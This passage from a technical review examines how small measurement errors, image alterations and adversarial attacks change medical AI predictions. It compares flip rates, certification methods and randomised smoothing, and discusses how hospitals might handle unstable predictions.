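The readmission model has by far the lowest flip rate and is also the worst at ranking patients, and the two are probably connected. The model's average squared error implies that only about one patient in nine was readmitted, and a model that ranks patients so poorly would rarely predict a risk above 50%. If the decision threshold was 50%, as it was for the synthetic patients, nearly every decision was "no" and very few were close to changing. A hospital trying to prevent readmissions would choose a much lower threshold, where the flip rate could be far higher.

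The result also depends on which perturbations are used. For the synthetic patients, flip rates ranged from 2.5% for one of the age changes to 10.1% for the larger amount of noise. The model would have passed if tested only with the age changes and failed if tested only with the noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept that the score depends on the chosen perturbations as much as on the model, and that its confidence interval doesn't account for this choice.

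The score is an average over patients, so, like the averages for the pancreatic and breast cancer tests, it does not show which patients' decisions changed. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that the perturbed risks ranked patients in nearly the same order, and concluded that the changed decisions were concentrated among patients near the threshold. Listing the results by patient would identify those whose decisions changed, but four perturbations can only give each patient a flip rate of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so a per-patient check needs the hundreds of draws described above.

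### Does the type of model matter?

Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated the test on the synthetic patients with two other types of model.

| Model | Area under the curve | Average flip rate | Reliability result |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.961 | 6.4% | Fail |
| Logistic regression | 0.963 | 2.7% | Pass |
| Random forest | 0.955 | 1.9% | Pass |

A buyer who looked only at the area under the curve would have had no reason to expect this difference. The random forest's low flip rate is plausible because the model averages 300 trees, so a single split can move the average only slightly. XGBoost sums its trees, so several nearby splits can add up to a large jump.

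However, the comparison uses one synthetic dataset and one split into training and test patients, and an earlier study suggests the opposite. *Everything is Varied* tested seven types of model that diagnose COVID-19 from blood tests, using data from 1,422 patients. It altered each test patient's values to imitate assay error and natural variation within a person. The best area under the curve was 0.87 on the original data and 0.69 on the altered data. Gradient boosting, the method XGBoost uses, had the smallest drop in F1 score, and the random forest had a significantly larger one.

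The size of those losses is doubtful. The paper's formula sets the variance of each error to the CV times the patient's value, when that product should be the standard deviation. If the code follows the formula, then at a CV of 10% the simulated errors are about 16 times too large for an input of 0.04 and less than a quarter of the correct size for an input of 200. The simulated variation also depended on whether the patient really had COVID-19, which a hospital would not know when it ran the check.

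Models of the same type can react differently to the same change in a patient's data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) examined 15 trained copies of one patient-record model. Shifting the recorded time of day and restricting the laboratory inputs affected individual patients' predicted risks and the models' decisions differently from copy to copy. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a type of model is stable, and needs to repeat the check whenever the vendor retrains its copy.

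### Changing one input at a time

Some testers change a single input and hold the rest constant. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate diagnostic AI (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), recommends this as the standard robustness test. The tester adds increasing amounts of noise to one input across the whole test set and recalculates accuracy, sensitivity or the F1 score at each level. The robustness limit is the largest amount of noise at which the drop in performance is still acceptable, such as a fall of less than 5% in F1. The tester then repeats this for the next input.

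Testing one input at a time shows which measurement matters most, but it understates the total effect of the errors. For patient A, lactate errors alone change the decision in 4.5% of draws and creatinine errors alone in 0.1%. Together they change it in 7%, because a moderately low lactate and a slightly low creatinine can push the model's output across the threshold when neither would alone. The gap would usually be wider with 20 inputs. This method also misses interactions and correlated errors.

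The F1 score, like specificity, can hide individual changes that offset one another. For a single patient, varying all inputs together first makes more sense. If the flip rate is high, varying one input at a time then shows which measurement to repeat.

### Stress tests for images

Testers of image models usually apply standard alterations of increasing strength. In *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) changed the gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur of chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, at six levels of severity. The area under the curve barely moved in most cases, but the shares of sick and healthy patients that the models flagged at a fixed decision threshold did change. This can happen because the area under the curve depends only on how the scores rank patients. If brightening the images raises every score equally,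 the ranking stays the same, but patients just below the threshold cross it.

The transformer models, which use a newer network design, were generally more robust than the convolutional networks. But one transformer became much less robust when Islam and colleagues trained it from scratch instead of starting from a network pretrained on everyday photographs, so the design alone does not explain the difference.

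Such alterations are still common. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) tests chest X-ray models with changes in noise, brightness and contrast at four levels. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, measure the probability that a model classifies a randomly altered image correctly. One of their networks classified 90.7% of the original images of bowel tissue correctly, but scored 40.2% under motion blur. Their score compares each prediction with the true label, so it counts images that the network already got wrong, but blur must still have changed a correct answer to a wrong one in at least 50% of cases.

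The Imperial College group behind the 2023 tests has since questioned whether these alterations resemble a change of scanner. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model to redraw a patient's image as if it came from another scanner, while keeping the anatomy mostly the same. They trained pneumonia detectors on chest X-rays from one of two manufacturers and tested them on real images from the other. They compared the real change in performance with the changes on redrawn images and on images with altered gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness or blur.

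When the detectors moved to Philips scanners, their performance fell, and the simple alterations consistently underestimated the fall. When they moved in the other direction, their performance improved, and only the redrawn images predicted this. Across both directions, the real changes in performance correlated at 0.93 with the changes on redrawn images and at 0.30 with those from the best simple alteration. In a similar test on mammograms, the redrawn images correctly predicted the direction of the change in 96% of cases but underestimated its size.

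The correlation of 0.93 overstates the method's precision. It comes from 18 results, nine for each direction, so a method can score highly just by predicting a fall for one scanner and a rise for the other. Kendall's tau, which uses only rank order, was 0.49. A method that separated the two scanners perfectly but ordered the nine detectors at random within each would score about 0.53. The redrawn images therefore predicted whether performance would rise or fall, but there is little evidence that they predicted which detectors would handle the scanner change best. Each simple alteration was also tested at only one strength, and Stammel and colleagues acknowledge that the right strength is hard to choose.

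A hospital would need scans from the new machine to train such a generator, but not their diagnoses. The hospital could then use the generator to redraw one patient's X-ray as if each scanner had taken it, and check whether the classifier's decision changes. Stammel and colleagues measured average performance and did not test this use. The decision could also change because the generator altered the patient's anatomy, so a radiologist would have to compare the two images before attributing the change to the classifier.

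## Finding or bounding the largest possible change

Random draws can miss the rare combination of errors that would change the output most. A tester can instead search for that combination or prove a limit on how much the output can change. A search can show that a decision is unstable by finding errors that change it, but only a proof can show that no error within the chosen range would do so.

### Typical and worst-case changes

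Patient A has a 23% risk of needing intensive care, just above the 20% threshold. Ordinary errors in his lactate and creatinine move his logit by about 0.125. If both readings are two standard deviations too high, his true lactate is 1.8 and his true creatinine is 0.9. With those values his risk falls to 18%, and the hospital no longer calls the senior doctor. If the errors are independent, both readings will be at least this far too high only about once in 2,000 measurements.

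Smaller errors are enough to reverse the decision. To first order, an error of $k$ standard deviations in both inputs moves the logit by

$$k\,(1.1 \times 0.1 + 1.2 \times 0.05) = 0.17k,$$

so his margin of 0.186 disappears when $k$ is about 1.1.

In the worst case the two effects add up, whereas random errors partly cancel. With two inputs this makes little difference (0.17 against 0.125). But if $n$ inputs have equal influence and each is off by one standard deviation in the harmful direction, the output moves $\sqrt{n}$ times as far as it typically would under random errors. For a greyscale scan of 224 by 224 pixels, that is 224 times as far. A classifier can therefore be stable under random noise but fail badly when someone deliberately chooses a change of the same size.

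### A lower bound and an upper bound

An attack search uses the gradient to look for the most damaging change within a permitted range. The fast gradient method takes one step, usually moving every input by the full permitted amount in the direction its gradient indicates. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient each time and moving any input that leaves the range back to the edge.

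The true worst-case change in a model's output lies between the largest change found by a search and a certified bound. The search gives a lower bound because it may miss a larger change, while the certified bound is an upper limit that the change provably cannot exceed.

The tiny ReLU network from earlier shows how wide the gap can be. Its output is

$$f = \text{ReLU}(0.5L + C) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(L - 3C),$$

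and for a patient with a lactate of 2.95 and a creatinine of 1 it equals 2.475. Suppose the lactate may be wrong by 0.3 and the creatinine by 0.1, about two standard deviations each. At the patient's values the second node is off and both gradients are positive, so a one-step search raises both inputs and finds an output of 2.725. The true maximum is 3.625, which requires a *lower* creatinine, because that switches the second node on. Starting the search from random points in the range would solve the problem here. In about 42% of them the second node is already on, and the gradient leads to the right corner.

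The simplest way to get an upper bound is to track the lowest and highest value of each node. The first node can't exceed 2.725 and the second can't exceed 0.55, so the output can't exceed $2.725 + 2 \times 0.55 = 3.825$. This bound is higher than the true maximum because the two nodes reach their maximums at different creatinine values.

| Method | Highest output | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 2.725 | Lower bound |
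| True worst case | 3.625 | Exact value |
| Linear bounds | 3.625 | Upper bound |
| Local Lipschitz constant | 3.725 | Upper bound |
| Interval bounds | 3.825 | Upper bound |

At a decision threshold of 3, the one-step search would miss a real change of decision, and at a threshold of 3.7, the interval bound could not rule out an impossible change.

### The local Lipschitz constant

The local Lipschitz constant is the steepest average slope between any two points in a region $X$:

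$$L(f,X) = \sup_{x \neq y \in X} \frac{\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert}{\lVert x-y\rVert}.$$

Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, prove that the local Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm of the Jacobian in the region. At a kink, they use the Jacobians of nearby points. Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, point out that the proof also requires the region to be convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A box of possible measurement errors meets this condition.

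In the tiny network, one standard deviation is about 0.15 for lactate and 0.05 for creatinine. When the range limits each input separately, the relevant norm is the sum of the absolute rates. With rates measured per standard deviation, the sum is 0.125 at the patient's own values and 0.625 where the second node is on. Using the larger sum, changing each input by up to two standard deviations can raise the output by at most 1.25, to 3.725. The sum at the patient's own values would give a limit of 2.725, which is lower than the true maximum.

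In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) use this shortcut in a method they call certification, estimating each Lipschitz constant from the gradient at the image itself. On 11 medical image tasks, they grouped predictions by confidence and calculated a limit on how far confidence and accuracy could diverge in each group when images change slightly. On the eight tasks without distribution shift, the limit held in 90–99% of groups for transformer models. On the three with distribution shift it generally held less often, and for a ResNet18 network it held in only 23–57% of groups. The limit may fail because of the gradient estimate, but also because the formula accepts a 5% chance of statistical error and treats any accuracy lost to an attack as sampling error. Fillioux and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient is an approximation, so their limit is better read as an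 estimate than as a guarantee.

### Exact answers for small networks

Every ReLU is either on or off. Jordan and Dimakis encode these states in a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and use standard software to find the steepest combination. This took 69 seconds on average for networks with 60 hidden neurons that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s.

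Quick estimates can be far from the exact constant. Taking the largest gradient among randomly chosen points gave a value 42% too low, and multiplying together the largest possible effect of each layer gave one 213% too high. Jordan and Dimakis also prove, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, that no fast algorithm can guarantee a close approximation for every ReLU network.

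Nazarov and colleagues gave each method one minute on untrained networks. In that time, exact calculation could handle 192 neurons, and their improved sampling method could handle 704. Sampling gives only a lower bound on the largest possible change, so it can't certify that no larger change exists.

### Bound propagation for larger networks

Linear bound propagation encloses each uncertain ReLU between two straight lines. In the tiny network, the upper line for the second node rises from 0 at an input of −0.65 to 0.55 at an input of 0.55. The bound is still a formula in lactate and creatinine, so both nodes use the same creatinine value, and the bound is exactly 3.625. In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines accumulate. Software can reduce them by separately bounding two cases, one with a chosen node on and one with it off.

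Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to the Jacobian in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*. For a six-layer network that classifies small photographs, they obtained an average constant of 25,096 in 137 seconds, compared with 87 million from multiplying the layers' constants. Even the smaller constant is far too loose to guarantee a decision, because if brightness runs from 0 to 1, it would let a logit move by 98 when every pixel changes by 1/255.

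Bounding the logits directly usually works better. *TorchLean* (2026) states that a classifier's prediction cannot change if the lowest possible logit of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible logit of every other class. For a regressor, the same calculation gives a guaranteed range for the output in its own units, such as mmHg.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well 13 programs proved or disproved such statements.

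| Network | Parameters | Cases settled by the best-performing program |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network, small photographs | 3.6 million | 89% of 200 |
| Two residual networks, smaller photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 80% of 200 |
| VGG16, full-size photographs | 138 million | 100% of 18 |
| Regressors predicting the life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 100% of 62 |

Some of the VGG16 cases changed only a single pixel, so that result is less impressive than it looks. The difficulty of a case depends on the permitted change as much as on the size of the network, and also on the type of network. On two transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, the overall winner settled only 61.5% of cases, although a lower-ranked program reported proofs for all 200. The organisers of several benchmarks had removed easy cases, so these percentages may understate performance on ordinary images.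 None of the image networks processed medical scans.

Developers can train a network to be easier to certify, but this may make it less accurate. One such network in the competition classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and software could prove that 66.0% would stay correct under any change of up to 2/255 per pixel. For a similar network trained and tested at 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

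A certificate can also be wrong because of errors in the software that produces it. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports errors in the design and code of earlier certifiers. In the competition, eight of the 13 programs, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

### Randomised smoothing

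Randomised smoothing works for a classifier of any size or design. The tester adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each and takes the most common class. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of copies gives that class, then for two classes the vote cannot change within a distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations of a bell curve.

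For patient A, noise equal to the measurement errors leaves the decision unchanged in 93% of copies, so $R$ is about 1.48 standard deviations. $R$ limits the combined size of the two errors, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The tester estimates $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee uses the lower confidence limit of $p$. With 7 changed decisions in 100 draws, the certified distance is 1.09 standard deviations, and with 700 in 10,000 it is 1.44.

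The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original model's single answer, so a hospital would have to use the vote. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on sampling. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that the technique was designed for classification, so a regressor needs a different guarantee.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies smoothing to ResNet-50, a standard network for full-size photographs, with a noise level of 0.5 and 10,000 noisy copies per image. Even if the network gives all 10,000 copies the same label, the certified distance at the paper's error level of 0.1% is about 1.6. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that distance changes each pixel value by roughly one brightness level out of 255, and a new scanner could easily change the image by more.

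Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, identify two practical obstacles to randomized smoothing. It requires tens of thousands of runs per input, and the model must be trained on noisy data, which can make it less accurate on clean data. Their alternative avoids that training and reduces the computation needed to certify an image by nearly a factor of ten.

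### Attacks on medical classifiers

Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, audited DenseNet121, a network often used for chest X-rays. They trained it on 600 images to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs, then tested it on 150 others. A one-step attack that changed each pixel by up to 2.1% of the brightness range reduced accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0%, so at least 41 correct diagnoses became wrong. Under attack, the model diagnosed non-COVID pneumonia in 24 of the 50 people with normal lungs.

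The one-step attack probably understates the worst case. When Gabriel and Yusuf doubled the permitted change, accuracy rose to 64.0%. A true worst case can't become milder as the range grows, because the larger range includes every change in the smaller one, so the attack must have missed some damaging changes.

In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) used projected gradient descent to attack classifiers that detect fractures on X-rays. With a permitted change of 4/255, or 1.6%, a standard network's accuracy fell from 93.5% to zero. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to 87.0% for the best of five networks pretrained to resist attacks. A stronger search might reduce the 87.0% further, so it is not a guaranteed minimum.

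### When the gradient hides the problem

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are zero or misleading, so searches based on them miss a small change that would reverse the decision. Suppose the software for the infection model rounds lactate to the nearest 0.5 mmol/L before using it. A patient with a lactate of 1.76 and a creatinine of 1 then gets the same 23% risk as patient A. The gradient for lactate is zero, so the search changes only creatinine and finds that a reversal takes an error of 3.1 standard deviations. But lowering lactate to 1.74, a change of about a quarter of one standard deviation, makes it round to 1.5 and lowers the risk to 15%.

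Saturated probabilities can have a similar effect, so attackers worked from the logits to defeat the defence described earlier. A tester should suspect masking if random draws change a decision that the gradient search could not, or if a larger permitted change does less damage. The second sign can also come from a weak search, as it may have in the chest X-ray audit.

The verification competition tested a related problem with 60 cases, some with counterexamples hidden where gradient searches would struggle to find them. A simple program that combined projected gradient descent with bound propagation found no counterexamples, while the overall winner found 45. The simple program left those cases unresolved because it reports stability only when it has a proof, but a tester who treated a failed search as a pass would have approved them.

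### Do worst cases matter in a clinic?

The usual objection, made by Balendran and colleagues, is that adversarial inputs do not arise in ordinary care. The factor of 224 shows why random noise would almost never produce one on a scan. Gabriel and Yusuf respond that scanner calibration and JPEG compression alter pixels by about as much as their attack did, so models may already be failing in routine use. But a change of the same size in a different direction may not change the diagnosis. They could have tested their claim directly by compressing their 150 test images and counting the changed diagnoses, but they report no such experiment.

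The objection is weaker for a model with a few laboratory inputs. Both of patient A's readings will be at least 1.1 standard deviations too high about 2% of the time, so ordinary measurement error can push them in his worst direction. Scanner differences, unlike random noise, can alter a whole image in a consistent pattern.

Another argument for worst-case tests is that they expose models that rely on fragile features, such as faint textures that have little to do with the disease. Najafi and colleagues found that explanation maps from the attack-resistant networks matched clinician-marked fracture areas more closely than the standard network's maps did. This supports the argument, but the networks also differed in design, which may partly explain the closer match.

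The case for finding or bounding the largest possible change is clearest for security, because an attacker will deliberately choose the rare direction that causes a large change. *FocusBranch* (2026), which certifies images against arbitrary changes to a small number of pixels, lists medical imaging among the settings that need protection. But *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and a guarantee for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel does not protect against someone replacing the patient's scan with another person's.

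## Deciding what to do with an unstable prediction

Patient A has a 23% risk of needing intensive care, and there is about a 7% chance that error-free measurements would put him below the 20% threshold. The hospital must decide whether to act on the model's answer despite this uncertainty. It can repeat the blood test, leave the decision to a clinician, or report a range of risks. If many patients are affected, the hospital can restrict the model's use, or the developer can withhold it.

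### Possible responses and who bears the cost

Repeating the measurement helps when the cause is random error, but not when the device always reads too high. Averaging two readings divides the random error by $\sqrt{2}$. If patient A's average matched his first reading, his 7% would fall to about 2%. The hospital should use the average, because the second reading alone is as noisy as the first. Most of the burden of a repeat falls on the patient, who may face another needle, another dose of radiation or a delay.

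The benefit of a repeat can be small because, as long as the model's risks are accurate, a wrong choice does the least harm for patients near the threshold. If a needless call to the senior doctor does harm $C$, a 20% threshold implies that calling her to a patient who needs her has a benefit of $4C$. At risk $p$, a call therefore has an average net benefit of $(5p-1)C$. If patient A's true risk is 18%, calling the doctor does an average net harm of only $0.1C$.

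The case for repeating a recording is stronger when instability reveals that the recording is poor. In *Quantifying deep neural network uncertainty for atrial fibrillation detection with limited labels*, Chen, Javadi and colleagues (2022) hid random tenths of 10-second heart tracings and measured how much a model's predictions varied. The variation differed significantly between clean tracings and those a physician had labelled noisy.

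One option is to withhold an unstable prediction and have the clinician decide without it, so that she cannot be swayed by an answer that a second blood sample might reverse. Scher and Trügler suggest something similar for insurers, with a person reassessing the less robust decisions. This takes more of the clinician's time, and the patient may have to wait. It reduces errors only if she does better than the model on the patients whose predictions are unstable.

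Showing an interval takes little effort and suits regressors well. For patient A, the interval would be 19% to 28%. The clinician must still decide how to act on a range that includes the threshold, and she may assume that it covers every source of error when it covers only measurement error.

Reporting the average output over altered copies of an input is riskier because it replaces the model's prediction with a new one. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) reports that a classifier's average output on altered copies of a medical image systematically differs from its output on the original.

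Restricting the intended use makes sense if the instability is concentrated in an identifiable group, such as patients whose lactate is measured with a handheld device. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* recommends looking for such groups when retraining causes the instability, and the same search works when small input changes cause it. However, the excluded patients lose any benefit the model offers.

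Withholding release is the most drastic response, and Bellibatlu and colleagues designed their pass-or-fail test for this decision. The case for withholding a model that fails is strongest when a different code for the same diagnosis reverses its decisions, because the developer can fix that. A few predictions close to the threshold are not a defect, since any useful model will have some patients there. A delay hurts both the developer and the patients for whom the model would have been stable and useful.

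### Are unstable predictions wrong more often?

Sending unstable cases to a clinician is most useful if the model is wrong more often in those cases. Whether it is wrong more often depends partly on the threshold. Most studies take the most probable class as the prediction, which for two classes means a threshold of 50%. The predictions closest to the threshold are then also the least certain.

At a threshold of 20% this no longer holds. If the infection model's risks are accurate, about 19% of patients just below the threshold will need intensive care although nobody called the doctor, and about 79% of those just above it will not need intensive care although the doctor was called. Calls at a risk of 45% are far more stable, but 55% of them are still needless. The error rate jumps at the threshold and then falls slowly as the risk rises, so instability is a poor guide to which calls are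 needless.

#### Evidence from perturbing the model

Some of the most systematic evidence comes from a related method that perturbs the model and leaves the patient's data alone. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, start from a generative classifier, which learns how often each class occurs together with each combination of patient features. They replace a share $\varepsilon$ of this learned distribution with any other distribution, and find the smallest $\varepsilon$ that could change the prediction:

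$$\varepsilon = \frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the joint probabilities of the two leading classes, where each joint probability is the chance of seeing that class together with the patient's exact features. If there are only two classes and these probabilities are 6% and 2%, the model is 75% confident and $\varepsilon$ is 0.038. For a rarer kind of patient, with probabilities of 0.6% and 0.2%, the confidence is still 75% but $\varepsilon$ is only 0.004. The measure can therefore mark a prediction as fragile because the model has seen few similar patients, a weakness that can't be detected from confidence alone. A "local" version perturbs the model's component probabilities separately.

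Their first experiments used artificial data and a naive Bayes classifier, which treats features as independent within each class. They trained it on 25, 50 or 100 cases, with varying amounts of distribution shift. They then ranked 1,000 test cases by robustness and by five uncertainty measures, some of which needed 10 retrained models. As the training sets shrank or the shift grew, accuracy among the top-ranked cases fell less when they ranked by robustness than when they ranked by uncertainty.

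In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) tested naive Bayes and generative forests, a relative of random forests, on 14 public datasets. They rejected the least reliable predictions step by step and averaged the accuracy of the rest. Local robustness gave the highest average accuracy on six datasets with naive Bayes and seven with generative forests. With only 50 training cases and a fifth of the training values corrupted, it was best on nine datasets with naive Bayes.

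The medical results are less favourable. Four of the 14 datasets concern diagnosis (one on breast cancer, one on lymph node disease and two on heart disease), and each was tested with two classifiers. Under normal conditions, local robustness performed better in three of these eight comparisons and an uncertainty measure in the other five. Across all the datasets, combining robustness with uncertainty worked better than either alone in only 15 of 56 comparisons. In the rest, the combination tied with or did worse than one of them.

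The September 2026 extension, Detavernier and De Bock's *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, tests three ways of perturbing the model against six uncertainty measures on 11 datasets. The table gives the average accuracy on the remaining predictions for three measures: the robustness measure with the best overall average for each classifier, the model's own confidence, and the total uncertainty of an ensemble of 10 retrained models.

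| Share rejected | Naive Bayes: robustness | Confidence | Ensemble | Generative forest: robustness | Confidence | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.2% | 82.2% | 82.5% | 84.0% | 83.8% | 84.1% |
| 25% | 85.3% | 85.1% | 85.4% | 86.5% | 85.3% | 86.5% |
| 75% | 91.6% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 89.8% | 84.2% | 88.7% |
| 90% | 93.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% | 90.5% | 81.4% | 87.8% |

The large differences appear only when 75% or more of the predictions are rejected, which few clinics could manage. When 10% are rejected, robustness is about as good as confidence. Its practical advantage over the ensemble is that it requires no retraining.

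These experiments do not show whether a prediction that changes with a patient's blood test result is more likely to be wrong. None of them altered a test patient's data, and they excluded continuous features, which include most laboratory values. *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (Lassance and De Bock, 2026) extends the approach to continuous features and to any classifier that outputs probabilities.

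#### Evidence from altering medical images

Studies that alter the input have mostly used images. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues tested three networks on more than 242,000 retinal photographs. They made 20 altered copies of each test photograph, averaged the predictions, and used the spread of the predictions as a warning sign. They compared this spread with the confidence of a single run.

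For one general-purpose network, the altered copies seemed to help with two diseases. When the network answered only for the 90% of patients whose predictions ranked as most reliable, its error rate for macular degeneration was 12.2% using altered copies to rank them and 18.6% using confidence. For glaucoma, the rates were 10.8% and 14.5%. For diabetic eye disease, the altered copies ranked errors less well than confidence did, and no method could keep the error rate at 5% when the network answered for more than 6% of patients.

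Averaging also changed the predictions, so the gains do not show that the spread is a better warning sign. In a second network, pretrained on retinal images, averaging reduced the area under the curve for macular degeneration from 0.883 to 0.810. The error rate among retained patients still fell, perhaps because fewer healthy people had an average above 50%. A fairer test would keep the original predictions and use the altered copies only to rank those predictions.

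In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) ran a test closer to this. They applied six mild alterations to each image, including rotation, blur and JPEG compression. Their score combined how often the predicted class stayed the same with how little the confidence changed. Across 201 evaluations on everyday and medical images, the score was worse on average than confidence at detecting errors on clean data in every family of models. For one family, the area under the curve was 0.057 lower, and the score took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

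Chapagai and colleagues found much the same on chest X-rays. They tested how well the margin and agreement between altered copies each detected false alarms, using two networks at three sites. The margin was the best single signal in five of the six combinations of network and site, with areas under the curve of 0.646 to 0.685, where 0.5 is chance. In the sixth, agreement scored 0.616 and the margin 0.607.

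### What instability adds to closeness to the threshold

Kalita and Singh's mathematics explains why instability adds so little on clean images. A perturbation can change the predicted class only if

$$\text{margin} \leq \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta z \rVert,$$

where the margin is the gap between the two highest logits and $\Delta z$ is the change in all the logits. The original output already contains the margin, so re-running the model adds only the size of the change. Kalita and Singh compared predictions with similar margins and found that this size detected errors with an area of 0.515, barely better than chance.

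Instability did add information when something had distorted the confidence. It worked better than the margin on everyday photographs with added noise, but not under other kinds of distribution shift. It also separated attacked images from clean ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83, against 0.37 for confidence. The value for confidence was below 0.5 because attacked images tended to get higher confidence than clean ones.

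With laboratory data, the size of the change can vary widely between patients with the same margin. Suppose a second patient has the same readings as patient A, but his lactate was measured with a handheld device that has an error of 0.2 mmol/L instead of 0.1. His risk is also 23%, but his flip rate is 21% instead of 7%. Similarly, the decision tree described earlier gives the same risk to patients with lactates of 1.5 and 2.0, but only the patient at 2.0 is close enough to the split for measurement error to change the decision.

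Clinicians can therefore use the flip rate to identify patients whose measurement is worth repeating, which they cannot always do from the prediction's distance to the threshold (the margin). This makes the flip rate useful even if it is no better than the margin at detecting wrong diagnoses.

### What other warning signs require

| Signal for one patient | What it needs besides the model and the patient's data |
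|---|---|
| Closeness to the threshold | Nothing |
| Flip rate | The size of the measurement errors |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | Several trained models, and usually the training data |
| Robustness quantification | The model's probabilities, and for some versions its internal structure |
| No-flip certificate | Other patients' data, without diagnoses |
| Conformal prediction | Other patients' data, with diagnoses |

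*Uncertainties in outcome modelling in radiation oncology* points out that ensembles need support during training or an additional model, whereas altering the inputs works with any finished model. Ensembles also do not always give a better signal. When Jebeli and colleagues trained five versions of each network's final layer, the spread of the versions' predictions was worse at ranking errors than simple confidence in all nine combinations of disease and network.

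Conformal prediction returns a set of classes instead of one. In a common version, the tester runs the model on patients with known diagnoses and records the probability it gave each patient's correct class. If, for example, 90% of those probabilities are at least 30%, the set for a new patient includes every class with a probability of at least 30%. A patient with probabilities of 65% and 35% gets both classes, and the hospital can treat that as a reason to refer the patient.

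If new patients resemble the earlier ones, about 90% of the sets will contain the correct class. This is an average over patients and does not guarantee a correct set for any one patient. Jebeli and colleagues aimed for 90% and achieved 86–95%, but did not systematically examine how large the sets were. Size matters because a set that contains both classes always includes the correct one but does not help a clinician choose between them.

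Kalita and Singh's no-flip certificate applies the same idea to stability. The tester alters the images of earlier patients, records $\sqrt{2}$ times the largest logit change for each patient, and finds a threshold that 95% of these recorded values do not exceed. A new patient whose margin is above the threshold gets a certificate without re-runs. At most 5% of all patients will get a certificate and still have their predicted class change under the tested alterations. But if only 10% of patients get certificates, up to half of those certificates could be wrong.

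### Choosing a cut-off

A hospital needs patients whose true diagnoses it knows to find out whether a flag is useful. Suppose it has 1,000 such patients, the model is wrong about 100 of them, and the stability check flags everyone with a flip rate of at least 10%.

| | Wrong | Right | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 110 | 150 | 27% |
| Not flagged | 60 | 790 | 850 | 7% |
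| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

The error rate is 27% among flagged patients and 10% overall, so the flag is informative. Choosing 150 patients at random would have found about 15 errors instead of 40. But the flag misses 60 errors, including every error the model made with a stable output.

Referral studies using other uncertainty scores have produced similar figures. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, referring the most uncertain 20% of retinal images raised accuracy from about 87% on all images to at least 90% on the rest, which implies an error rate of at least 25% among the referred images. In *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions*, a simulated referral of 20% raised accuracy from 92.4% to 98.2%, which implies an error rate of about 31% among those referred.

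To choose the cut-off, the hospital can divide the same 1,000 patients by flip rate.

| Flip rate | Patients | Wrong | Error rate | Errors missed if flagging stops here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% or more | 50 | 18 | 36% | 82 |
| 10% to under 30% | 100 | 22 | 22% | 60 |
| 2% to under 10% | 150 | 18 | 12% | 42 |
| Above zero, under 2% | 200 | 17 | 8.5% | 25 |
| Zero | 500 | 25 | 5% | 0 |

Suppose clinicians correct every error they review, and the hospital will accept up to 10 reviews for each error corrected. It should then flag every group with an error rate of at least 10%, which puts the cut-off at a flip rate of 2%. The error rate of each added group matters more than the average across all flagged patients. If the hospital flagged all 500 patients with a flip rate above zero, the average error rate would be 15%, but the last 200 reviews would correct only 17 errors, fewer than the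 20 needed to meet the hospital's limit.

Clinicians also make mistakes, but *Embracing the uncertainty in human–machine collaboration to support clinical decision-making* assumes in its evaluation that the human is always correct, because it has no data on human accuracy. If clinicians were wrong about 15% of patients in every group, reviewing the second group would correct a net 7 errors per 100 reviews, and reviewing the third would add errors. In that case, the hospital should flag only predictions with flip rates of 30% or more.

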